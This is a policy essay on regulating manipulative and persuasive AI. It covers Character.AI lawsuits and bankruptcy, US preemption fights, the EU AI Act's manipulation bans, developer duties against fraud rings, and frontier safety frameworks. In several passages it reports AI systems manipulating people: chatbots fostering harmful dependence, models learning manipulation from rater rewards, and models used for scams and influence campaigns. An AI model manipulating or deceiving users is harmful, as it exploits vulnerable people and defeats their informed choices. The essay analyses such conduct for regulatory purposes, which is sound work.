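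Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her claims included product liability, negligence and violations of Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI settled several such suits in early 2026, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The amounts are not public, and the settlements produced no ruling on whether building users' attachment to a chatbot is unfair.

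Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It cited both high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company had long spent more than it earned.

The sale gives a rough idea of what claimants might recover. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a company called Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims.

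That makes $44.7 million in cash. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) reports that the company estimates its liabilities at $50–100 million, so the cash would cover between 45% and 89% of them. Injured users could recover a smaller share, because bankruptcy costs and any secured lenders are paid first, and new claims could add to the liabilities. Other assets, such as money in the bank, could raise their share.

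Bankruptcy also pauses most private lawsuits against the company. A state can usually continue a case to protect the public, but can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, a user harmed before the sale probably couldn't recover damages from the new owner, even though the same chatbot would still be running. The hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

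Claimants may do better against defendants who are not bankrupt, so Kentucky's decision to name the founders matters more. Google, which paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology, was also a defendant in the families' suits and joined the settlements.

The states have tried to use the sale of Character.ai to change how the platform operates. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract. The company has since said that it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

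### State laws that name AI are easier to preempt

Since 2025, federal efforts to preempt state rules on AI, that is, to override them with federal law, have mostly targeted laws that name the technology. They have targeted older bans on deception much less directly.

| Federal effort | State laws it targets | Laws of general application | Outcome or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Laws regulating AI and automated decisions, for ten years | Largely spared if they treated AI like comparable tools | The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
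| Executive order, December 2025 | "State AI laws" that conflict with federal policy | No clause that attacks or protects them | Signed, but can't displace a state law by itself |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws "targeting the development of AI models", for three years | Outside that phrase on its face | Released as a draft |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Depends on how the final text defines a state AI law | Under negotiation in September |

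President Trump signed the executive order after Congress failed to pass a ban on state AI laws. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties had urged Congress not to add such a ban to a defence bill, as Morristown Minute's *36 AGs Warn Congress Against Ban on State AI Protections* reports. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a proposed federal law that would preempt state AI laws except on certain subjects, including child safety. Companion-chatbot disclosure laws are exposed because they name the technology, but those that protect children might fall within that exception.

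A president can't repeal state law by order, so the effort depends on courts, agencies and Congress. The Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on state AI laws, and 23 attorneys general replied that it had no authority to preempt them, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

The House draft's wording comes from Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A ban on deceiving customers doesn't target the development of models. A ban on sportsbooks using AI to time offers arguably doesn't either, because it restricts how a business uses a model that someone else may have built. Opponents read the draft more broadly, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes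 the Senate version, which would combine preemption with a federal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by mid-September 2026.

Federal officials are also using the ban on deception against state AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies which "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with such laws may deceive consumers (quoted in Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) says the risk is greatest when a company doesn't clearly disclose the changes. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that the proposal singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed.

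Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government shouldn't appoint itself the judge of truth. A policy statement doesn't bind courts, and obeying a public statute probably doesn't deceive anyone. But the theory that an undisclosed change to a model's answers can mislead consumers could also apply to commercial steering, such as an undisclosed instruction to promote sponsored books.

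A generally worded state law could still be preempted, because a preemption clause could depend on what the state demands. A late Senate compromise in 2025 would have protected consumer-protection laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Under a clause like that, Kentucky could probably still seek penalties for false marketing. Florida would have more trouble, because it is asking a court, under general law, to control how OpenAI develops its models.

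## How does the EU's ban on manipulative AI combine the two?

US regulators have to apply general laws on deception and unfairness to persuasive chatbots. The European Union has similar laws, but since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has also banned manipulative AI. The ban is technology-specific because it applies only to AI systems, but it is also conduct-based because it forbids them only when they influence people in certain ways and significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

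Article 5 contains two such bans. The manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a), covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The vulnerability ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit a weakness due to someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

### What an authority has to prove

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) lists four conditions for each ban, which must all be met and be connected by a plausible causal link. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably start from them.

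For each condition, the table gives one example that meets it and one that doesn't. All but the first row come from the guidelines. An example in the middle column meets the condition in its row, but it is illegal only if it meets the others too.

| Condition | Meets it | Doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | A trained model that picks who gets a bonus | An employee with a spreadsheet |
| Technique (manipulation ban) | A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam | A chatbot that gets facts wrong by accident, if its maker warned users and added safeguards |
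| Vulnerability (vulnerability ban) | Adverts for predatory loans aimed at poor postcodes | Adverts aimed by phone model or travel habits |
| Distorted behaviour | A wellness chatbot that gets users to exercise without rest or water | Recommendations based on preferences that users can see and control |
| Significant harm | A chatbot that sells fraudulent products and causes large losses | A music service that reads users' moods to choose songs |

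The first condition covers both the company that supplies an AI system and the company that uses it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt, but criminal use never counts as personal, so the ban applies to a scammer working alone. Free, open-source systems are not exempt. The European Commission also expects the supplier of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against manipulation it can reasonably foresee. Covering suppliers is one advantage of naming the technology. In the Rytr case, the FTC struggled to hold a toolmaker responsible for deception by its customers, whereas the AI Act treats putting a manipulative system on the market as an offence in itself.

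The Act also settles, at least for AI, that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, because the ban extends to influence that people notice but can't resist. According to the guidelines, visible labels can reduce the risk of deception, but some people will be deceived despite them, which fits the experiments on labels.

A distortion is "material" if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The usual test is the effect on the average member of the group that the system targets. When a system tailors its messages so closely that there is no useful average, an authority may look at the effect on particular individuals instead.

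Nobody has to prove that a particular person's behaviour changed, because a likely effect is enough. As in FTC cases, figures for a whole group of customers would be sufficient evidence of that effect. But an authority would also have to show that an offer impaired the customers' judgement, because any successful advert changes what some people do.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, the relevant factors are its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the victims are. The number of victims counts, but the effect on each person must also be material. This is stricter than US unfairness law, which can add up small losses. An EU authority would probably need to find customers who had lost much more than the $40 each in the earlier betting example.

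The vulnerability ban does not require a special technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision, on the theory that the people it protects are already less able to resist. It covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Under the guidelines, over-indebtedness or temporary unemployment may count as an economic situation, but loneliness is excluded because anyone can be lonely. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so a gambling disorder could arguably qualify, but one bad evening would not.

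### What does "objective or effect" do to proof of intent?

Both bans apply if the system has either "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to distort behaviour. The final text also covers unintended distortion, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that studies data protection.

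An authority can therefore win a case without proving what anyone at the company intended. This matters for AI because a model can learn manipulative behavior on its own. According to the European Commission, this can happen when the training data contains many examples of manipulation, or when training rewards manipulative replies because human raters score them higher. A rule that required knowledge or intent could miss both cases.

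Intent still matters in a weaker form. The manipulation ban covers "purposefully manipulative" techniques, which seems to require intent. Under the guidelines, the phrase describes what a technique is designed or objectively aims to do, but the Court of Justice could interpret it more strictly. The guidelines also excuse "merely incidental" manipulation if the supplier took appropriate precautions. Under them, it also matters whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

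In practice, then, a case is likely to resemble one about negligence. The company's lawyers will argue that nobody meant to hurt anyone, but they will also produce risk assessments and test results to show that the company took care. An authority can challenge this evidence more easily than a claim about motives, but relying on it favors companies with good paperwork.

### Does the ban have the weaknesses of both kinds of rule?

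The ban is open to the objection that it has both the gaps of a technology-specific rule and the burden of proof of a conduct-based one, and both points are largely right.

The guidelines call it manipulation for a system to secretly infer consumers' emotions in order to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. A sportsbook's model that secretly infers from betting records when a customer is having a bad evening, and times a bonus for it, would probably use a forbidden technique too. But the sportsbook could still escape the ban by replacing the model with a threshold that a manager chose, or with an employee using a spreadsheet.

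The burden of proof is just as serious a problem. Suppose a company contests the technique, the distortion, the harm and the causal link, and the authority has an 80% chance of proving each. If those chances were independent, the authority would win about 41% of its cases (0.8⁴). The figure could be higher, since the same records may help to prove several points. Still, each extra condition gives the company another way to win. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective.

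High fines normally make companies more cautious, but they also make this ban narrower still. A violation can cost €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because these are the Act's heaviest penalties.

Two legal scholars have identified forms of influence that the bans handle badly. Tegan Cohen argues that software that learns about one person can find a weakness specific to them, which a list of vulnerable groups won't cover. For example, a recently divorced man who bets when he can't sleep may not be old, disabled or poor. The guidelines partly address this by saying that the manipulation ban may cover weaknesses outside the list, including loneliness. But an authority using that ban would also have to prove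 that the software used a forbidden technique and impaired the person's judgement, which the vulnerability ban was meant to make unnecessary.

Mark Leiser is concerned about gradual influence, in which many small design choices can shift someone's habits over months even though no single message distorts a decision. The guidelines state that psychological harm can build up over time and that authorities should consider cumulative effects. That helps, but gradual harm is still hard to trace to its cause because other things in a person's life also change over those months.

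For companion chatbots, much then depends on medical evidence, because a regulator looking only at the software might struggle to tell a harmful app from a lawful one. In one of the European Commission's examples, a companion app uses emotional cues to make users dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. In another, a similarly human-like app increases engagement but is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment, so it is lawful.

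One benefit of the combination is that it should catch little harmless activity. Using a model to pick the date of a cautious customer's birthday bonus would violate a simple ban on AI-timed offers, but not Article 5. The Act's recitals also say that ordinary advertising isn't harmful manipulation in itself. Requiring both a technology and a harmful act makes a rule less over-inclusive but more under-inclusive.

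### Do other EU laws fill the gaps?

The European Commission responds to much of this criticism by saying that other laws apply alongside Article 5. Conduct that Article 5 doesn't cover may still violate consumer, data-protection, discrimination or criminal law, or the EU's rules on political advertising. Several of these other laws deal directly with manipulation, and those in the table apply whether or not AI is used.

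| Law | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation ban | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Manipulative techniques that distort behaviour | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any business dealing with consumers | Misleading, aggressive and other unfair practices | None beyond a likely effect on a consumer's decision |
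| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | Interfaces that deceive or manipulate users | None |
| Audiovisual Media Services Directive, Article 9 | Audiovisual media services | Subliminal techniques in advertising | None |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Any business with an online interface | Interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers | None beyond that likelihood |

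Unlike the older directive, the EU's ban on manipulative AI requires significant harm, so the directive is usually the better tool for a dispute between a business and a consumer.

#### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

This 2005 directive applies whether a business uses a spreadsheet, a threshold or a trained model. The test is whether a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Accurate information can still be misleading if its presentation distorts that decision. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's judgement.

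A truthful betting offer is therefore more likely to be illegal under EU law than under US federal law, where the FTC would have to show that customers couldn't reasonably avoid the loss. But the case wouldn't be easy, because the directive treats exploiting a serious misfortune as a sign of an aggressive practice only if the business is aware of the misfortune. A sportsbook could deny being aware if its model never labelled anyone a problem gambler.

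Article 5 also covers some harms that the directive doesn't. The directive governs commerce, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that pushed lonely users towards political violence but sold nothing. Article 5 applies outside commerce too, and it covers physical and psychological harm as well as lost money. So the Commission's answer is fairly convincing for consumers but weaker for everyone else.

#### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

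Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. Such designs are often called "dark patterns", and one example is a cancel button that is hard to find. The ban excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data-protection law already covers, so it doesn't reach most manipulation of consumers. It also applies only to platforms that spread other people's content, so a sportsbook's own app would normally fall outside it, as would many companion chatbots.

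#### The ban on subliminal advertising

A 1989 directive banned subliminal techniques in television advertising, and the ban is now part of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, notes that the Commission sees Article 5 as supporting that directive's aims.

The older ban prohibits a specific act and requires no proof of intent or harm. An inspector can check for a hidden image by playing the advert frame by frame. Bird & Bird's *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act* points out that many scientists doubt such messages change behaviour at all, so a regulator who had to prove that a flashed image caused significant harm might never win a case. Article 5 extends the idea to apps, games and headsets, but it does require the regulator to prove significant harm.

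The ban on subliminal advertising may be easy to enforce but prevent little harm. If the technique doesn't work, advertisers lose almost nothing by obeying the ban.

#### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed to replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the directive came before personalisation, influencer marketing and in-app purchases. Despite its name, the new act would also govern offline selling.

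The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes several changes that bear on automated persuasion:

- Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every business that has an online interface.
- An annex would list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation.
- The test for a vulnerable consumer would include a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair judgement, as well as age and disability.
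- The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements that affect much of the EU.

The third change partly meets Cohen's objection, because a person could be vulnerable for a week or an evening. The proposal also has an anti-evasion clause, which Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) list in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* as a ban on any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. They welcome the power to update the list of unfair designs, but want it to cover offline practices too, so that the law stays technology-neutral.

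The proposal is weaker on the choice of who gets an offer. It would forbid adverts that use profiling if a business knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if it uses sensitive data such as health records. The preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment went further and would have banned personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities in general. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes, that ban is missing from the article on personalised advertising. It would have matched the sportsbook example more closely than any other rule in these laws.

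The proposal would similarly restrict personalised prices if they are likely to harm someone the business knows to be vulnerable. Businesses would not have to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. Privacy is a good reason for this, but it leaves a company that never checks for problem gambling at less legal risk than one that does.

The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of wasted time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that estimate in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but thinks the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The measures were not yet law in mid-November 2026, when the European Parliament and the member states' governments had still to take positions. The rules would start to apply a year after the final act enters into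 force.

### Has anyone enforced Article 5?

The manipulation and vulnerability bans took effect on February 2, 2025, and authorities could impose penalties from August 2. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action over the practices that Article 5 prohibits.

That was only about half a year after penalties became available, so it doesn't show that the bans had failed. Companies may have dropped the riskiest designs, or authorities may not have been ready to look for them. The second explanation has some support, since countries had until the same day in August that penalties became available to name their enforcement authorities. The guidelines became available in all EU languages only on July 29, 2025, four days before that deadline, according to the *Prohibited practices* page of Germany's Bundesnetzagentur.

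Responsibility for enforcement is also split among several authorities. Ireland published the bill to set up its system only in February 2026. Under the bill, the central bank would police prohibited AI in financial services, a workplace commission would handle employment, the media regulator would handle some practices on online platforms, and the data-protection commission would handle others. Specialist regulators know their industries, but someone harmed by a chatbot may not know where to complain, and each authority may see too few cases to build experience.

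Anyone who suspects a violation can complain, not just the victim. But a customer who receives a well-timed bonus can't see the model behind it, so people will probably report obvious scams more often than targeted offers.

### The ban on nudification apps

A much narrower ban under the same article began to apply on December 2, 2026. It covers "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The ban, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), applies to AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A companion provision covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fines are the same as for manipulation.

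An authority has much less to prove. It must show that the image is realistic and intimate, that the person depicted is identifiable, and that they didn't consent. It doesn't have to show that the image distorted anyone's behaviour or caused significant harm, because lawmakers decided in advance that making such an image without consent is harmful enough. They couldn't decide this in advance for persuasion, because the same technique can sell a bad loan or help someone stop smoking.

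Limiting the rule to AI also weakens this ban less than it weakens the manipulation ban. Someone who fakes a nude by hand with editing software escapes this ban, just as an employee using a spreadsheet escapes the other. But manual editing takes skill and time, so an app that handles thousands of photographs a day, unlike a sportsbook, could not easily stop using AI.

Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that suppliers must have adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection. Adequacy is harder to judge for a general image generator that blocks most requests to undress people than for an app that exists only to do so. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The ban is only days old, so its advantages are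 still predictions based on its wording.

Parts of the manipulation ban could take the same form. For example, lawmakers could ban AI systems from imitating a real person's voice without consent to ask for money. An authority could prove a violation from a recording, even if the victim hung up. A rule of this kind would not cover the midnight bonus, because no single act involved in it is always wrong.

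## Which kind of rule suits the misuse of frontier models?

The misuse of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is harder to police than misconduct by a sportsbook, which is a licensed company that its regulator can locate. The person who misuses a model often has no link to the company that trained it, and may be anonymous or abroad. Fraud law still covers that person's wrongdoing, but it gives the company almost no guidance on what to do. Lawmakers who want the company's help therefore have to give it separate duties, and they usually name the technology when they do.

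### Developer, deployer and user

A developer trains a model, a deployer builds it into a service, and a user uses the service. Suppose a small software firm sells a writing assistant that runs on a large developer's model, and a scammer uses the assistant to chat with people about a fake investment.

| Party | What it knows | What it can do | Duty that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | That the investment is fake | Stop lying | Don't commit fraud |
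| Deployer | Who pays for the account, and what the service is for | Check customers, limit accounts, follow up complaints | Know its customers and act on warnings |
| Developer | What the model can do and, if it runs the model itself, patterns across many accounts | Train the model to refuse, look for linked accounts, cut off access | Test, monitor, keep records and report |

One company can have two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its models and runs ChatGPT. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer is both deployer and user, and the developer sees none of the conversations.

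A conduct-based ban is well suited to people who misuse frontier models. A swindler chooses the victim, the lie and the bank account, and can't escape a fraud law by changing software. Intent is also easier to prove than in a case involving a sportsbook's model, because a person who makes up an investment does so deliberately.

The same ban gives a developer little guidance. The developer has lied to nobody. A request for a friendly message about a savings product could come from a bank or a swindler, and much of a long scam is small talk. Laws against helping a crime generally require some knowledge of the crime, and a developer doesn't have that knowledge about most users. The FTC faced a similar problem with Rytr, whose review-writing tool also had honest uses.

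Lawmakers could instead require developers to "take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable fraud". This conduct-based duty wouldn't go out of date. But until a court ruled on a case in which somebody had already lost money, a developer wouldn't know whether reasonable care meant testing every release, reading users' chats or hiring fifty investigators. On Kaplow's reasoning, such questions are worth settling in advance when they come up often, as they do for companies with millions of users.

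### The case for duties on developers

The best argument for these duties is that the developer may be the only party that can see the whole scheme. A victim sees one conversation, and a police force may receive only a few complaints. A company that runs the model can see thousands of similar conversations from linked accounts. The company is also easier to find than the user, like the telephone carrier in the Biden robocall case.

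El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons why generative AI creates new risks of harmful persuasion. A model can adjust its approach with each reply, long conversations allow pressure to build in steps too small to notice, and nobody reviews most conversations. The third reason supports monitoring most directly. A scam ring that uses a model needs fewer accomplices than a scam call centre, so there are fewer people who might talk to the police.

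Companies have to keep records before anyone knows they will matter. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that information about a serious incident is often "dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident. Incident reports also matter because a ring that loses its accounts with one developer can open new ones with another, which won't know what to look for unless somebody tells it.

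Developers can also test for manipulation before release. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a method in which researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to a conversation with a model or to a comparison without AI, then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. Researchers also record how often the model attempts manipulation and how well it works. The study had 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. The model used manipulative tactics when researchers told it to, and changed what some people believed and did.

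### The case against them

Cost is a weak objection to testing by the largest companies. Paying each of those participants £12 an hour for half an hour would cost about £61,000. Staff would cost more, but a frontier developer can afford both. Small developers might not be able to, which is a reason to exempt them from human trials.

A more serious problem is that test results predict harm poorly. In the petition experiments, a model's effect on opinions did not predict how many signatures it produced. Fraud depends even less on persuasive power, because a scam that fails with 199 people out of 200 can still be very profitable if each attempt costs pennies. A test of a model's persuasiveness would miss a danger that comes mostly from volume.

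Open-weight models limit what any monitoring can achieve, because a ring that loses its accounts can run one on its own computer.

Monitoring also means watching honest users. Suppose there are 100,000 fraudulent conversations among 100 million honest ones about money, and a filter catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 90,000 fraudulent conversations and a million honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. If staff paid $30 an hour spent two minutes on each alarm, the review would cost about $1.1 million, and most of what they read would be honest people's questions about debts, pensions and divorces.

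A company can do better by looking for linked accounts that send similar messages and having staff read only the suspicious groups. Staff then don't read most users' conversations, but the company must know more about who its users are and which accounts belong together.

### What misuse reports contain

Most public evidence of misuse comes from the developers. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some involved in scams, influence operations and cyberattacks. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users offered several companies' models to people running romance scams.

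These figures count what the companies found, and nobody knows how much they missed. A rise could mean more misuse or better detection. The figures also give little indication of how much money victims lost, which a lawmaker would need to know to compare the harm with the cost of monitoring.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case where persuasive power seems to have mattered little. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts from Russia that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. The institute's website published copied academic work under false attributions and a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. The campaign was elaborate but appears to have reached relatively small audiences. Investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and worked outwards to the website, and no test of the model before release would have revealed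 the fake institute.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The code of practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties, and signing it isn't conclusive evidence that a company has done so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer has to:

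1. Write scenarios of how the model could cause the harm.
2. Analyse the risk using research, tests and monitoring.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, by criteria that it has set and justified in advance.
4. Add safeguards if it isn't, then assess the risk again.

The developer does this at least before putting a model on the market. It also reviews its whole approach every year, or sooner if a serious incident suggests the approach is failing, and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy.

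The code is technology-specific, but unlike a ban on AI-timed offers, it forbids no message and lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Its value therefore depends on whether the AI Office challenges weak answers. The code covers models rather than the services built on them. Developers should consider how others are likely to build on a model, but deployers and users have no duties under the code. Signatories also agree to interpret it in light of its purpose, which works as a mild anti-evasion clause.

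The code's coverage is still incomplete. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says developers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models released before August 2, 2025, into compliance. Meta, which publishes open-weight models, declined to sign the code in July 2025.

### How companies treat persuasion

Leading developers also publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for and the steps they will take if a model becomes too capable. Their treatment of persuasion has changed several times.

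| Document | Date | Treatment of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | One of four tracked risks |
| OpenAI, revised Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Removed |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025, revised April 2026 | Exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Harmful manipulation covered |
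| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Harmful manipulation listed, with no risk tiers |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | July 2026 version | No threshold |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI moved persuasion to its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It didn't assess persuasion against each criterion, but persuasion most likely fails the last one, since it usually works slowly and people can change their minds. That reasoning suits propaganda better than fraud, because a fraud victim who stops believing in an investment may never get the money back.

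In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion was no longer even on OpenAI's list of risks to research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be leaving persuasion to society and regulators, or handling it under its existing policies.

A year later, manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written for regulators and covers California law and the EU code. The framework lists manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. But OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks, not of manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI has an interest in that view, since monitoring can't delay a launch, but the Russian campaign is some evidence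 that it's right. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August, prompted by hacking risks rather than persuasion.

#### Google

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably result in severe additional harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

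Like any test of persuasive strength, the threshold can miss harm from a model that rarely succeeds. A model that got one person in 200 to send money might not count as "systematically" changing behaviour, however many people it talked to.

Google also takes other companies' models into account. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's release probably adds less risk. That is true of any single release, but if every developer reasons this way, each can use the others as an excuse.

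#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This is an argument for binding law, which can apply to competitors at the same time, though not to a group misusing a downloaded model.

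The policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not for persuasion. It leaves other harms to Anthropic's usage rules. The separate compliance framework that Anthropic wrote for California's law and other regulations does cover harmful manipulation.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic assess manipulation in documents written for regulators but not in their voluntary ones. The EU code probably explains much of this difference. If so, legal duties can change which risks companies consider, although OpenAI has so far added only a heading on manipulation, with no test for it.

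### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing public-safety risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic, which supported SB 53, says the law also requires incident reports, protects whistleblowers and exempts smaller companies. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

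These laws address catastrophes. OpenAI's framework for complying with California's law covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. A fraud ring that stole $5 million would cause only 1/200 of those losses, so a developer could comply fully without looking for such a ring.

Companies' proposals for new laws have a similar focus. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four risks in Anthropic's 2026 proposal: biological weapons, large-scale hacking, loss of control and AI that automates its own research.

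### 100,000 investment chats

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fraud ring abroad uses a general-purpose model to chat with 100,000 people about a fake investment, 10,000 a week for ten weeks. One in 200 sends money, and the average loss is $10,000, so 500 victims lose $5 million in total. The ring spends $500,000, mostly on finding people and moving money, and makes a profit of $4.5 million. Police have a 2% chance of catching it.

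**A fraud law alone** already forbids everything the ring does. In the earlier model of evasion, stopping would be cheaper than carrying on only if the fine exceeded $220 million, and a ring abroad would be unlikely to pay it. Losses stay at about $5 million.

**A ban on AI persuasion** might read "No one may use AI to persuade another person to invest." The ring would then break two laws instead of one, with the same 2% chance of getting caught. Even perfect enforcement might not stop the scam, because the ring could use people instead. Conversations with ordinary people cost £2.80 each in the study of expert persuaders, so 100,000 would cost £280,000. Real scams take longer and people may persuade less well than AI, but the ring could pay several times that and still profit. The ban would also force a bank to switch off a chatbot that encourages customers to save for retirement.

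**A fraud law joined to developer duties** adds the risk that the developer will cut the ring off. Suppose the developer has a 30% chance each week of finding the ring and closing its accounts at the end of that week. The ring would then operate for an expected (1 − 0.7¹⁰)/0.3, or about 3.2, weeks before being cut off or finishing. It would reach about 32,000 people on average instead of 100,000.

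The total loss depends on what the ring does after it loses access. Let *f* be the share of chats it completes before then, here 0.324, and let *r* be the success rate of its next-best method divided by that of the original. The expected loss is $5 million × (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*).

| Rule | What the ring does | Expected loss | Honest activity affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud law alone | Carries on | About $5 million | Almost none |
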